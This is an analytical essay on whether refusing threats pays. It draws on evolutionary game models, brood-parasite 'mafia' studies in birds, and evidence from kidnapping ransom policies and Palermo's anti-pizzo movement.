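In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton argue that the burden of adapting depends on how many different situations people face. In their game, two players choose how active to be, and each one's activity may help or harm the other. Earlier models predicted that players would evolve to be spiteful when activity is harmful. At a moderate level of harm (κ = −0.5 in the paper's notation), a player would come to count each unit the other gained as a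 loss of 0.2. A player known to be spiteful is more active, and a rational opponent responds by becoming less active.

DiGiovanni and colleagues then let players commit to a fixed action and ignore the opponent's preferences. Spiteful opponents can't influence such players, much as threats can't influence someone who always refuses them. If reasoning puts rational players at even a slight disadvantage, the only stable strategy in a single game is to always play the action that is the best reply to itself, so the winning players are inflexible but not aggressive.

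With several games, a fixed player needs a separate rule for each one, and rational players may return to the population. In simulations with two games, they did so when each extra rule reduced a player's payoff enough. DiGiovanni and colleagues used reductions 100 to 200 times as large as the one for being rational. They concede that this may look unrealistic, but think it plausible because people develop the ability to reason once, while learning and applying special rules keeps taking effort. The games are symmetric, unlike threats, so the figures don't apply to threateners. Still, a gang that sends everyone the same kind of demand has little use for flexibility, while one that kidnaps, blackmails and smuggles may need it. Targets have an advantage because "never pay" is a single rule that covers all of these.

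### The advantage of adapting slowly

People can adapt at different speeds, between full flexibility and none. Hilbe and colleagues compared extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma within one population and between two populations.

In one version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. Two players who always cooperate each earn 2 per round, and two who never cooperate earn 0. An extortioner who wants to earn three times as much as the victim cooperates 60% of the time if the victim always cooperates. The extortioner earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 per round and the victim earns 0.6 × 3 − 1 = 0.8. If the victim stops cooperating, so does the extortioner, and both earn 0. Cooperating is therefore the victim's best reply, but refusing would hurt the extortioner more, since the extortioner would lose 2.4 and the victim 0.8. Refusal also hurts the threatener more in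 the threat table, but the gap is much smaller. Compared with yielding, it leaves the target 4 worse off and the blind committer 5 worse off.

In a large population, extortion doesn't last, because as extortioners spread, they meet each other more often and earn nothing when they do. They can still help cooperation start. They can replace players who never cooperate, since the two types earn the same against each other. A more cooperative strategy, which repeats its last move if that worked and switches otherwise, can then replace the extortioners.

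When extortioners and their victims belong to separate populations, extortioners don't meet each other, but they can gain in the short term by abandoning extortion. In the example, an extortioner whose victim always cooperates could earn 3 instead of 2.4 by never cooperating. The gain ends when the victim adapts and stops cooperating. Extortion therefore lasts only if extortioners are stubborn enough to pass up this short-term gain.

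Adapting slowly can have the same effect as ignoring a target. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the smaller organisms that live inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the smaller organisms evolved faster, they gained at first because they could adjust quickly to their hosts. In the long run, however, the slower hosts extorted them, taking more than 90% of the surplus on average. Biologists call it the Red King effect when the slower-evolving species gets the larger share.

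In the threat model, the side that learns more slowly also has an advantage, and that side can be the targets. With 30% blind committers and 70% who never threatened at the start, and no newcomers, refusal prevailed only if about 76% of targets refused at first. This share is for targets and threateners who learn at the same speed, and it depends heavily on their relative speed.

| Speed at which targets learn, compared with threateners | Share of targets who have to refuse at first |
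|---|---|
| One hundredth | 44% |
| One tenth | 52% |
| The same | 76% |
| Three times | 92% |
| Ten times | 99.7% |

Targets who learn slowly keep refusing long enough for blind committers, the threateners who ignore their targets, to die out. Targets who learn quickly notice sooner that yielders lose less, so they give in while many blind committers remain to benefit. This is a problem for targets who decide separately, because learning quickly usually benefits each individual. A group of targets could do better by adopting a policy that is hard to change.

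If new blind committers keep arriving, slow learning delays the loss of refusal but does not prevent it. At the earlier entry rate, refusal fell from 99% to 60% in about 85 units of time. If targets learned a tenth as fast, the same fall would take roughly 850. Holding refusal steady would also require only 0.004 new refusers per unit of time, instead of 0.04, so a training programme that is too weak for quick learners may be enough for slow ones.

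Threateners can also be slow to adapt. A gang that depends on income from its threats has to change quickly when targets refuse, but one with a rich sponsor can ignore its losses for years. If threateners respond to their losses a tenth as fast as targets do, they have the advantage shown in the table's last row, and nearly every target has to refuse from the start for refusal to win. If both sides slow down equally, the same side wins, but the contest lasts longer and threateners carry out more threats before it ends.

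## Can refusal breed more carried-out threats?

In the models so far, blind committers only lose by carrying out threats. But if a threatener can return to the same target, the harm may persuade the target to give in. Threateners who carry out threats can then gain from people who would never have given in to a bluffer, so refusal may increase the number of such threateners.

Biologists have studied this possibility in brood parasites, birds such as cuckoos and cowbirds that lay eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the chicks. Many hosts accept these eggs, even when the eggs look nothing like their own. They may not have had time to evolve a defence, or they might too often throw out their own eggs by mistake if they tried to reject foreign ones. *Bullies of the Bird World* (Kuznik 1997) describes a third explanation, the *mafia hypothesis*, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi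 proposed in 1979. Hosts may accept foreign eggs because parasites return and destroy the nests of hosts that reject them. The egg is the demand and the loss of the nest is the threatened harm. The birds don't have to understand any of this, as long as parasites differ in whether they destroy nests and hosts differ in how they respond.

### Evidence from nests

Manuel Soler and colleagues tested the hypothesis in southern Spain, where great spotted cuckoos lay in magpies' nests. According to Kuznik, they removed the cuckoo eggs from 29 nests between 1990 and 1992 and left them in 28 others. Sixteen of the 29 nests were later found completely destroyed, compared with 3 of the 28. The team had never seen cuckoos attack nests, so they had to infer who was responsible. By 1997, researchers looking for the same behaviour in Israel and Japan had not found it, and some specialists remained unconvinced.

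Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance of parasitic eggs*, had better evidence about the culprits because they controlled which birds could reach the nests. In Illinois, they studied prothonotary warblers, which accept brown-headed cowbird eggs. The nest boxes stood on greased poles that kept out nearly all other predators. Cowbirds could get through a 44 mm entrance but not a 32 mm one, while warblers could use either.

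| Treatment | Nests | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbird eggs removed, cowbirds could return | 46 | 56% |
| No cowbird eggs laid, cowbirds could enter | 72 | 20% |
| Cowbird eggs left in place, cowbirds could return | 32 | 6% |
| Cowbird eggs removed, cowbirds then shut out | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds shut out from the start | 16 | 0% |

The fourth row shows that removing the cowbird eggs did no harm by itself, so the cowbirds are the most likely cause of the damage. Nests without the cowbird eggs produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests where the eggs stayed, so accepting the eggs was the better policy, at least for a single nest. Hoover and Robinson did not measure a whole season, in which a pair that lost its eggs could nest again.

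The 20% in the second row suggests that cowbirds also destroy nests for a reason other than punishment. A parasite that finds a nest too late to lay in it can destroy the eggs, wait for the hosts to start again and lay in the new nest, which is called *farming*. If cowbirds only farmed, they should have destroyed the nests in the first two rows equally often. They didn't, so Hoover and Robinson conclude that cowbirds both farm and retaliate. The difference may overstate retaliation, though, because cowbirds had certainly found every nest in the first row but may have missed some in the second.

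Whatever the motive, cowbirds laid in 85% of 20 replacement nests, compared with 36% of 81 other nests from the same period. However, at least six to eight female cowbirds used the area, so the female that laid in a replacement nest may not have been the one that destroyed the original.

Some hosts also respond to the harm as the hypothesis requires. J. J. Soler and colleagues (1999), in *Change in host rejection behavior mediated by the predatory behavior of its brood parasite*, put foreign eggs in magpies' nests, noted which pairs rejected them and then simulated an attack on the nest. Magpies that had rejected the first egg tended to accept one in their replacement nest where cuckoos were common, but not where cuckoos were rare or absent. This makes sense if magpies give in only when another attack is likely.

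Retaliation doesn't seem to be universal, even among cowbirds. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) examined records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia. Researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46, and the nests without cowbird eggs did better. However, they had removed the eggs for other reasons, without a proper control. Only 5 of the 46 nests where the eggs remained produced any young juncos, so these hosts had little to gain by accepting the cowbird eggs.

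A threat works only if giving in leaves the target better off than the harm would. Giving in doesn't help most hosts of the common cuckoo, because the cuckoo chick pushes everything else out of the nest. Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2024), in *Video evidence that cuckoos farm their hosts by ejecting nestlings*, point out that retaliation can't evolve here, but farming can, where a cuckoo destroys a nest so that the hosts build another it can lay in. They filmed a common cuckoo throwing all seven chicks out of a redstart nest in under a minute. The redstarts built a new nest nearby, and eight days after the attack it contained a cuckoo egg. Attacks on nests are therefore weak evidence of a threat unless they depend on what the host did.

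### Hosts that give in after one attack

*Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2014) models two types of parasite. A non-retaliator lays one egg per nest and moves on if the host rejects it. If a host rejects a retaliator's egg, the retaliator destroys the nest and then lays another egg in the host's replacement nest. Retaliators lay fewer eggs per season because checking on hosts and punishing them takes effort.

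There are three types of host. Accepters keep the first foreign egg, and rejecters never keep one. *Conditional accepters* reject the first egg but accept the second if the parasite has destroyed their nest. Earlier models left this type out, so they couldn't show whether retaliation changes what a host does next.

In the paper's example, a host lays five eggs. It loses one when a parasite visits. Raising a foreign chick and having to lay again each set it back by the equivalent of one more. The table shows how many of its own young a host raises.

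| Host | Non-retaliator visits | Retaliator visits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepter | 3 | 3 |
| Conditional accepter | 4 | 2 |
| Rejecter | 4 | 0 |

If every host is a rejecter, neither type of parasite reproduces. Retaliators are then no worse off than non-retaliators, because their only handicap is laying fewer eggs, which makes no difference when no host accepts them. But in the threat model, a blind committer loses 3 for every threat carried out, so universal refusal does select against commitment. The bird model tracks only the shares of the two types, so it cannot show parasites dying out for lack of hosts. This omission may not matter much for cowbirds, which can choose from about 140 host species, according to the Max Planck Society's *Fear of the cuckoo mafia*, and would not die out if one species rejected them.

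Universal rejection doesn't last if there are any retaliators. Conditional accepters, which refuse at first and give in after one attack, do as well as rejecters when a non-retaliator visits and better when a retaliator does, so they replace rejecters. This gives retaliators an advantage over non-retaliators. When all hosts are conditional accepters, half of a retaliator's eggs survive, compared with none of a non-retaliator's.

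Abou Chakra and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how flexible hosts and retaliating parasites first arise, since hosts gain by being flexible only if some parasites already retaliate, and parasites gain by retaliating only if some hosts are flexible. They suggest that flexibility might first evolve for another purpose, such as defence against nest predators. They also assume that flexibility does not itself reduce the number of young a host raises. If it reduced that number by 0.1, rejecters would do better than conditional accepters as long as retaliators made fewer than 5% of the visits.

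### Why the populations cycle

Since conditional accepters replace rejecters, the rest of the analysis leaves rejecters out. Let y be the share of accepters, and let bM and bN be the numbers of eggs that a retaliator and a non-retaliator lay in a season. Only accepters raise a non-retaliator's eggs, so a non-retaliator has bN × y young. A retaliator lays one egg with an accepter and two with a conditional accepter, or 2 − y per host on average, and each host raises one of them. A retaliator therefore has bM / (2 − y) young. The two types do equally well when

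bN × y = bM / (2 − y),

which rearranges to (1 − y)² = 1 − bM/bN, so that

y = 1 − √(1 − bM/bN).

If retaliators lay three quarters as many eggs as non-retaliators, half the hosts are accepters at this balance point. In the paper's example, retaliators lay 18 eggs and non-retaliators lay 20, a ratio of 0.9, and 68% of the hosts are accepters.

The share of retaliators at the balance point depends on the hosts' losses. A host that accepts the first egg loses the equivalent of one egg by raising the foreign chick. A host that tests the parasite by rejecting the first egg loses nothing to a non-retaliator and two eggs to a retaliator. The two policies are therefore equally good when retaliators make half the visits. Retaliators must be more than half of the parasites to make that many visits, because they lay twice in some nests and so visit fewer. At a ratio of 0.75, their share is two thirds.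 Retaliators then make half the visits and half of the hosts reject the first egg, so a quarter of all visits end with a destroyed nest.

If retaliating reduces a parasite's egg-laying further, so that the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.5, the share of retaliators at the balance point rises from 67% to 77%. A foreign egg is then less likely to come from a retaliator, so hosts have more reason to reject it, which gives parasites more reason to retaliate.

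The populations don't stay at this balance point. If accepters become slightly more common, retaliators have to lay a second egg less often and can visit more nests. A larger share of visits is then by retaliators, which makes accepting even more worthwhile. The initial disturbance therefore grows, and the populations move in widening cycles:

1. When most parasites are non-retaliators, conditional accepters spread, because rejecting the first egg usually works.
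2. Retaliators then spread, because only they can get eggs past these hosts.
3. As retaliation becomes common, accepters spread, since they keep their first clutch.
4. Hardly any host now rejects an egg, so non-retaliators, which lay more eggs, take over again.

According to Abou Chakra and colleagues, these cycles bring some types so close to extinction that in a finite population one type on each side would probably die out. Mutation or migration would have to bring the lost types back before the cycle could continue. A biologist who studied such a population for a few years might see only one stage of the cycle and conclude that hosts always accept, or that parasites never retaliate.

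### Farmers and repeat visits

Hauber (2014), in *Mafia or Farmer?*, reached the opposite conclusion about hosts. In that model, natural selection favours parasites that destroy nests, whether they retaliate or farm. But hosts always do better by rejecting foreign eggs, because a replacement nest is as good as the first and faces only the usual risk that a parasite will lay in it.

Suppose a host that accepts a foreign egg raises half a full brood. If it rejects the egg and loses its nest, it starts again. With a 36% risk of a foreign egg in the new nest, it can expect 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.82 of a brood. Even at 85%, the figure for the warblers' replacement nests, it can expect 0.575, so accepting is better only if replacing the nest also reduces the host's expected young by more than 0.075 of a brood. Retaliation therefore changes what hosts should do only if parasites usually come back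 and the attack itself does lasting damage.

*Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance of avian brood parasites* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) answers Hauber by assuming that retaliators return to the same host. It adds farmers, which destroy a nest before laying in its replacement, and hosts that accept an egg after any attack. If farmers lay at least as many eggs as parasites that never attack nests, they displace those parasites and cycle with retaliators as before. The share of accepters at the balance point is then 1 − √(1 − bM/bF), where bF is the number of eggs a farmer lays. If farmers lay fewer eggs, they disappear and the original cycle returns.

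Farming doesn't make hosts more willing to accept eggs in this model, because a farmer destroys the nest before the host has made any choice and doesn't retaliate if the host later rejects its egg. The host therefore can't learn from such an attack what will happen if it rejects the next egg. As a result, hosts that give in only after retaliation do better than hosts that give in after any attack.

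In the 2016 model, hosts also lose something by removing an egg. If that loss is half the loss from raising the foreign chick, and the other figures stay the same (with a ratio of 0.75), the share of retaliators at the balance point falls from 67% to 40%. If hosts lose more by removing the egg than by raising the chick, they all accept it and retaliators disappear. A population in which everybody gives in may therefore contain no one who would carry out a threat.

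### Committers, bluffers and targets who test them

Other threateners can produce the same cycle if they make repeated demands. Suppose a threatener makes five demands of the same target, with the usual payoffs, and staying ready to carry out threats lowers a blind committer's payoff by 1 per target. A *tester* refuses until the threatener carries out a threat, then gives in to every later demand. The table shows total payoffs over all five demands, with the threatener's first.

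| Threatener | Target is a yielder | Target is a tester | Target is a refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | 10, −10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blind committer | 9, −10 | 4, −14 | −16, −30 |

Without refusers, threateners benefit from committing only when enough targets test them, and targets benefit from testing only when enough threateners are bluffing. The two balance when 80% of targets are yielders and 71% of threateners are blind committers, and one pairing in seven then includes a carried-out threat. Over a full cycle, targets lose an average of 10 each, the same as if they all yielded, so testing doesn't help them as a group in the long run. In the model with selective threateners, the success of each kind of threatener made the targets it did best against more common, so the population settled into one of two stable outcomes. Here the population cycles because each kind's success makes those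 targets less common.

Under the replicator rule, these cycles stay the same size, unlike those in the bird model, which widen. If a few new blind committers keep appearing, the cycles gradually shrink until the population settles near the balance point. In either case, blind committers remain common, whereas a population of refusers would have made them rare.

The result depends mainly on repeated encounters. With three demands or fewer, a blind committer gains no more from a tester than it loses by carrying out the threat and staying ready to do so, so bluffers win. With twenty demands, the balance point has 91% blind committers and 97% yielders. Threats are then nearly always real, but threateners carry them out in fewer than 3% of pairings because hardly anyone tests them.

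Abou Chakra and colleagues found something similar in a larger simulation with 50 parasites and 1,000 hosts, where returning and retaliating could evolve separately. Parasites that destroyed nests without returning stayed rare, as did those that returned without having destroyed any. A threatener who meets each target only once can still gain from carrying out a threat if other targets hear about it, as may happen in human protection rackets.

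The population cycles only if commitment is also a burden when nobody tests it. Otherwise bluffers have no advantage among yielders, and the threat can persist unused. *An offer you cannot refuse* (Restif, 2013) describes such a case in a model of infection. A pathogen can become more harmful once its host's immune system responds. If it becomes at least twice as harmful, hosts can evolve never to respond. The pathogen's ability to become more harmful is then no burden, because it goes unused. Instead of cycles, the model can have two stable outcomes, one where hosts respond fairly quickly and one where they don't respond and the pathogen stays mild. This isn't quite a threat in the sense used here, because becoming more harmful benefits the pathogen once the host responds.

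Refusers would break the cycle, since a blind committer loses 16 to each of them. In a population of only refusers and testers, blind commitment is worthwhile only if more than 80% are testers. But testers do better than refusers whenever there are any blind committers, because a blind committer harms a tester once and a refuser five times. Bluffers don't change this, because a tester loses no more to a bluffer than a refuser does. They can make refusing the first demand better than yielding, as in the earlier model of targets who always refuse or always yield, but they give targets no reason to keep refusing after the harm.

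Something else has to turn testers back into refusers, and with these figures it has to do so at least as fast as new blind committers appear. Training staff only for the first demand would not be enough, since they would refuse, suffer the harm and then pay.

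## Has mass refusal reduced threats where people have tried it?

No country or city has achieved universal refusal, so the field evidence comes from partial attempts. The American and British governments refuse concessions to terrorist kidnappers, Italy made it harder for families to pay ransoms, and some shopkeepers in Palermo refuse to pay the Mafia. Threateners can respond to refusal by making fewer threats, targeting people who still pay, or doing more harm to those who refuse, and these effects are often mixed together in simple counts.

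Suppose that kidnappers seize ten Americans and ten Europeans a year. If the United States stops paying and the kidnappers respond by taking five Americans and fifteen Europeans, the total hasn't changed, but the American policy looks very successful because three times as many Europeans as Americans are now taken. If the captors then kill more of the five Americans, refusal has made things worse in a way that the number of kidnappings doesn't show.

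### Kidnappings by terrorists

The American policy dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that the government would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the group murdered the diplomats. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018) looked for an effect in the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. The numbers show no lasting fall after 1973. Americans also head the list of nationalities, followed by the British with 149, the French with 143 and the Germans with 108.

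Raw counts can't show whether refusal reduced kidnappings, because nobody knows how many Americans kidnappers would have taken if the government had paid. Americans also outnumber French people in many dangerous places. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tried to estimate that number with a statistical model in which the usual rate of kidnapping can jump at dates inferred from the data. They compared the United States and Britain with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries whose governments reportedly pay. The table gives the study's figures for the share of kidnappings that ended in concessions, as reported by Jenkins.

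| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that concessions to kidnappers encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, the range is 26% to 57%. They estimate that the United States and Britain avoided an 87% rise by keeping to their policy after 2001. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009) also found that past concessions did more than any other factor to generate later kidnappings. It shares two authors and much of its method with the 2016 study, so its support is only partly independent.

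The main weakness is that concessions and kidnappings can rise together even if one doesn't cause the other. A group that grows stronger in North Africa will seize more people and collect more ransoms, even if the ransoms don't encourage further kidnapping. Jenkins points out that al Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa found Europeans easier to reach than Americans or Britons. Eight of the ten reported payers also belong to the European Union, so the two groups of countries overlap, and finding similar results for both adds less support than it seems to.

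Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. In the threat model these are the same effect, because a threatener's average earnings depend on the share of targets who refuse. But the American policy binds only the government. Families, employers and foreign governments have often paid for American hostages, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. As some hostages came home, kidnappers took others. A kidnapper who judged by these events rather than by official statements would have had some reason to expect a reward.

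For the same reason, the number of Americans terrorists still kidnapped, about seven a year between 2010 and 2016, doesn't show how much kidnapping would remain if everyone refused to pay. The refusal threshold is also hard to test. If the table were complete, a kidnapper of Americans or Britons after 2001 would have broken even only if a success brought in more than eight times what a failure lost. With victims from the ten paying countries, a success would have needed to bring in about three times as much. Neither ratio is absurd, since Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed roughly 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentine guerrillas could get that much from one kidnapping. But governments hide their payments, so the recorded shares are probably too low, and the data don't include what kidnappers lose when they fail.

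Policing makes it still harder to isolate the effect of refusal. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador in 1970. Uruguay refused to release any for an American adviser. The Tupamaros killed him and later kidnapped the British ambassador. Kidnappings had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, after governments brutally crushed the guerrillas. Jenkins concludes that capturing kidnappers and destroying their groups matters more than the policy on concessions. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not curb kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. The two findings don't directly conflict, because arrests and the collapse of an organisation can stop people whom the risk of death does not deter. In the model, arrests remove blind committers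 whatever targets do, so a fall in kidnapping after a government stops making concessions may have little to do with its refusal.

### Threats that move to other targets

Argentina is the clearest case of displacement. When the government took a hard line against the first political kidnappings, the guerrillas turned to companies. They demanded food for the poor at first and cash later, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Foreign companies then brought their expatriate staff home, and the kidnappers took local employees instead. The government had partly protected itself, but the companies' payments made kidnapping a much larger business.

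Kidnappers may also change their methods. Brandt and Sandler found that aircraft hijackings and kidnappings are negatively correlated, which could mean that terrorists do more of one when the other gets harder. But a correlation can't establish that the same groups switched.

There is weaker evidence that kidnappers switch from one nationality to another. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary cites largely anecdotal evidence that kidnappers in the Sahel and northern Nigeria prefer Europeans to Americans. But New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), which covers 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken. Jenkins reports that a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point reached the same conclusion. They think jihadists mostly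 seize whoever they come across. Neither study counts how many people of each nationality the kidnappers could have taken, so both could miss a moderate preference.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because kidnappers can easily tell an executive from a government minister before seizing either but may learn a traveller's nationality only afterwards. Displacement is also one of the few signs in these data of what kind of threatener was involved. Blind committers have no reason to avoid refusers, so the Argentine groups that changed targets were behaving selectively. Kidnappers who don't change targets may not care about the victim's government, or may be unable to identify it in time.

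### What happens to the hostages

New America's counts suggest that hostages from the two countries with strict policies are in much more danger. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Nationality | Hostages since 2001 | Murdered by captors | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4% |

The gap is wider among hostages of jihadist groups. These groups freed 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Some of the gap comes from comparing different captors in different countries. But in Syria, ISIS held both Europeans and Americans, and it released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity.

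Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusal, because the United States was at war with ISIS and its predecessors, and the captors wanted revenge. Jenkins reports that Loertscher and Milton found that jihadists murdered 32% of their British hostages and other kidnappers murdered 6%, although the British government's policy was the same in both cases. Other kidnappers often wanted private ransoms, which may explain some of the difference, and the jihadists' hostility may explain some of it too.

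France comes closer to a test because its policy changed. After a failed rescue in 2010, President Sarkozy announced a harder line, with fewer ransoms and more rescues. Of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's data, 12 came after that rescue attempt. New America treats this as an effect of the move towards refusal, but several of the hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisal for them, which is a separate danger from refusing to pay. Attempts to rescue hostages from jihadists killed the hostage 20% of the time. France also departed from the new policy when it paid ISIS in 2014.

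Whether refusal led to more deaths overall depends on how much of the gap it caused. Captors murdered 15% of American and British hostages combined. If Brandt and colleagues' highest estimate is right, a policy of concessions would have meant 187 hostages for every 100 actually taken. Fewer of them would have died only if concessions had cut the share murdered to below about 8%. The share for other Western hostages is 4%, so refusal led to more deaths if it explains more than about two thirds of the difference between 15% and 4%, and nobody knows whether it does. This rough calculation combines two different sets of cases, and it leaves out the suffering of the extra hostages and any attacks their ransoms would have paid for.

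Kidnappers can also gain from killing a hostage whose government refuses to pay. Jenkins notes that terrorists may kill Americans to put pressure on other governments whose citizens they hold. This puts a few refusers among many payers in a particularly bad position, because harming them can persuade the others to pay.

The data rarely justify calling such kidnappers blind committers. Jenkins lists reasons why a refusal policy might not deter: kidnappers may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. They may want publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to murder someone and blame the government. Of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, remote tribal groups or individuals carried out 18, and unknown perpetrators, apparently mostly gangs who wanted cash from anybody, carried out 118. To identify a blind committer, a researcher would need to know what the kidnapper expected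 before the seizure and what the same kidnapper did after a refusal. Databases record the victim's nationality and the outcome, but not the kidnapper's expectations or the people whom a selective kidnapper considered and left alone. A kidnapper can also seize people blindly and only then decide whom to ransom and whom to kill, which combines two types that the models treat as separate.

### Italy's law against paying

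In March 1991, Italy passed a law meant to stop families from paying ransoms. It required the authorities to freeze the assets of kidnapping victims and their close relatives, which magistrates could previously do at their discretion. Kidnapping for ransom had almost disappeared by the late 1990s, so the law appears to have worked.

The decline in Italian kidnappings began too early for the law to have started it. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study centred on the Calabrian mafia, compiled records from police data and published case lists. Kidnappings fell from an average of 46 a year in 1974–84 to about ten a year in 1985–94, and more than half of that second period came before the law. Barbieri and Mete call the law a weak explanation and give more weight to political pressure and to changes in policing, including an operation in which armed police killed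 four would-be kidnappers before they could act. The drug trade had also become more attractive. Because their evidence consists of yearly counts and one detailed case, it can't show how much each of these other causes contributed.

The law also did not produce universal refusal. Barbieri and Mete think it highly likely that ransoms continued, some of them paid from secret state funds, and there was more evidence of payments in the 1990s than before. They describe in detail the case of Cesare Casella, whom kidnappers held for 743 days from January 1988. His family paid a billion lire that August, but the kidnappers called it a first instalment and asked for two billion more. He eventually freed himself. The threat models assume that a target who gives in loses a fixed amount, so they may overstate how well yielding works.

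*Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) studies how long captivity lasted in 134 Sardinian kidnappings between 1960 and 2010. After the law there were fewer kidnappings, and they either ended within days or lasted about 200 days, compared with an average of 57 for the whole period. Detotto and colleagues suggest that some kidnappers and families settled before the authorities could freeze anything, while other families needed months to raise money secretly. Captivity had been getting longer over the decades. After adjusting for this trend, they found that a hostage was about three times as likely to be released, be freed or escape on any given day after the law as before it.

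Kidnappers seem to have switched from long kidnappings to short ones, but only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the law. A separate estimate of the law's effect on kidnappings of four days or less is statistically significant but only about 6.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ in size, which suggests that the method had too little data. Families may not have reported some very short kidnappings. The study also excludes 28 cases in which the hostage died, so it can't show whether the law made kidnappings deadlier.

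Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that hostage deaths in Italy between 1960 and 2012 became more common when the penalty for kidnapping rose, since a kidnapper who already faced a severe sentence had less to lose by murder. Deaths became less common after Italy raised the penalty for murdering a hostage. Barbieri and Mete, however, see no marked change in the yearly death rate apart from a brief spike in 1989. The 2015 result concerns punishment, not refusal, but it bears on the model's figure for what a threatener loses by carrying out a threat. A government that wants people to refuse should keep that loss high, and a heavy sentence for the kidnapping alone can lower it. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, conclude that limiting families' ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent but may lead to more deaths and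 longer captivity. Evidence from Sardinia gives some support to the claim about deaths and captivity, but the claim about frequency relies on a decline that had several other causes.

### Shopkeepers in Palermo

Unlike kidnappers, extortionists who run protection rackets stay in the neighbourhood, deal with the same firms repeatedly, and can punish one to frighten the rest. In Palermo, activists put up anonymous stickers and banners against paying the *pizzo*, or protection money, and founded the association Addiopizzo in 2005. It keeps a public list of firms that refuse to pay, asks consumers to shop there, and works in schools.

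Lipari and Andrighetto (2021), in *The change in social norms in the Mafia's territories*, credit the Addiopizzo movement with reducing payments to the Mafia in Palermo over 15 years. They argue that earlier efforts by the authorities failed because paying had become a social norm, which the movement helped to change. But payments can fall without a fall in threats. If the number of firms that pay drops from 80 to 50, the Mafia may be asking fewer firms, or asking just as many and being refused more often.

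Data on extortion itself are hard to interpret. *Social change and anti-mafia movements* (2019) compared maps of extortion in Palermo and of firms that had joined Addiopizzo, for 2004–2015. It found marked differences between districts, but describes its material as problematic and offers several interpretations. Refusal may reduce extortion in a district, or firms may find it easier to refuse where the Mafia is already weak. Victims who refuse are presumably also more willing to talk to the police, so a district with more refusers could record more extortion even if less occurs there.

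The refusers also differ from other firms. *Resisting the Extortion Racket*, by Battisti, Lavezzi and colleagues, found that older firms and firms with more assets were less likely to join Addiopizzo. If the Mafia now leaves members alone, that could be because they refuse or because small, young firms were never worth much to it. An older, richer firm therefore can't infer much from the members' safety about what would happen if it refused too.

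A public list shows selective threateners which firms to avoid, but it doesn't protect those firms from someone who wants to punish a refuser as a warning to others. Comparing attacks on listed firms with attacks on similar unlisted firms would help show which kind of threatener is more common. The list is also meant to encourage other firms, but it may do this less well than it could. The Barcelona School of Economics' *Coordinating against the Mafia*, a project that planned a field experiment on trust among entrepreneurs, found early evidence that many member firms don't publicise their membership. Their neighbours may then think that refusal is rarer and more dangerous than it is.

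Addiopizzo's appeal to shoppers adds a payoff that the earlier models did not include: refusers can gain extra business. If 1% of threateners are blind committers and the rest make no threats, refusing is worse than yielding by only 0.04 per encounter, so extra business worth more than that makes refusal the better policy. If 30% are blind committers, the extra business has to be worth more than 1.2, so shopper support that keeps refusal going in a quiet district may be too weak to start it in a violent one. Fining people who pay has an effect only when somebody makes a threat, but refusers can earn the extra business even when threats are rare, as long as shoppers still care.

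## Is it rational to refuse a threatener who was never responding to you?

A target who faces a blind committer loses 2 by paying and 6 by refusing, so paying seems sensible if no later threatener will hear about the choice. Paying is also rational under *causal decision theory*, the most popular theory of rational choice among philosophers. On this theory, people should compare the effects of their available actions, and refusing now can't prevent a threat already made. Under *functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, people should consider what would happen if their method of deciding led to refusal wherever anyone used or predicted it. It can then be rational to refuse even after the threat arrives, because people who would refuse receive fewer threats.

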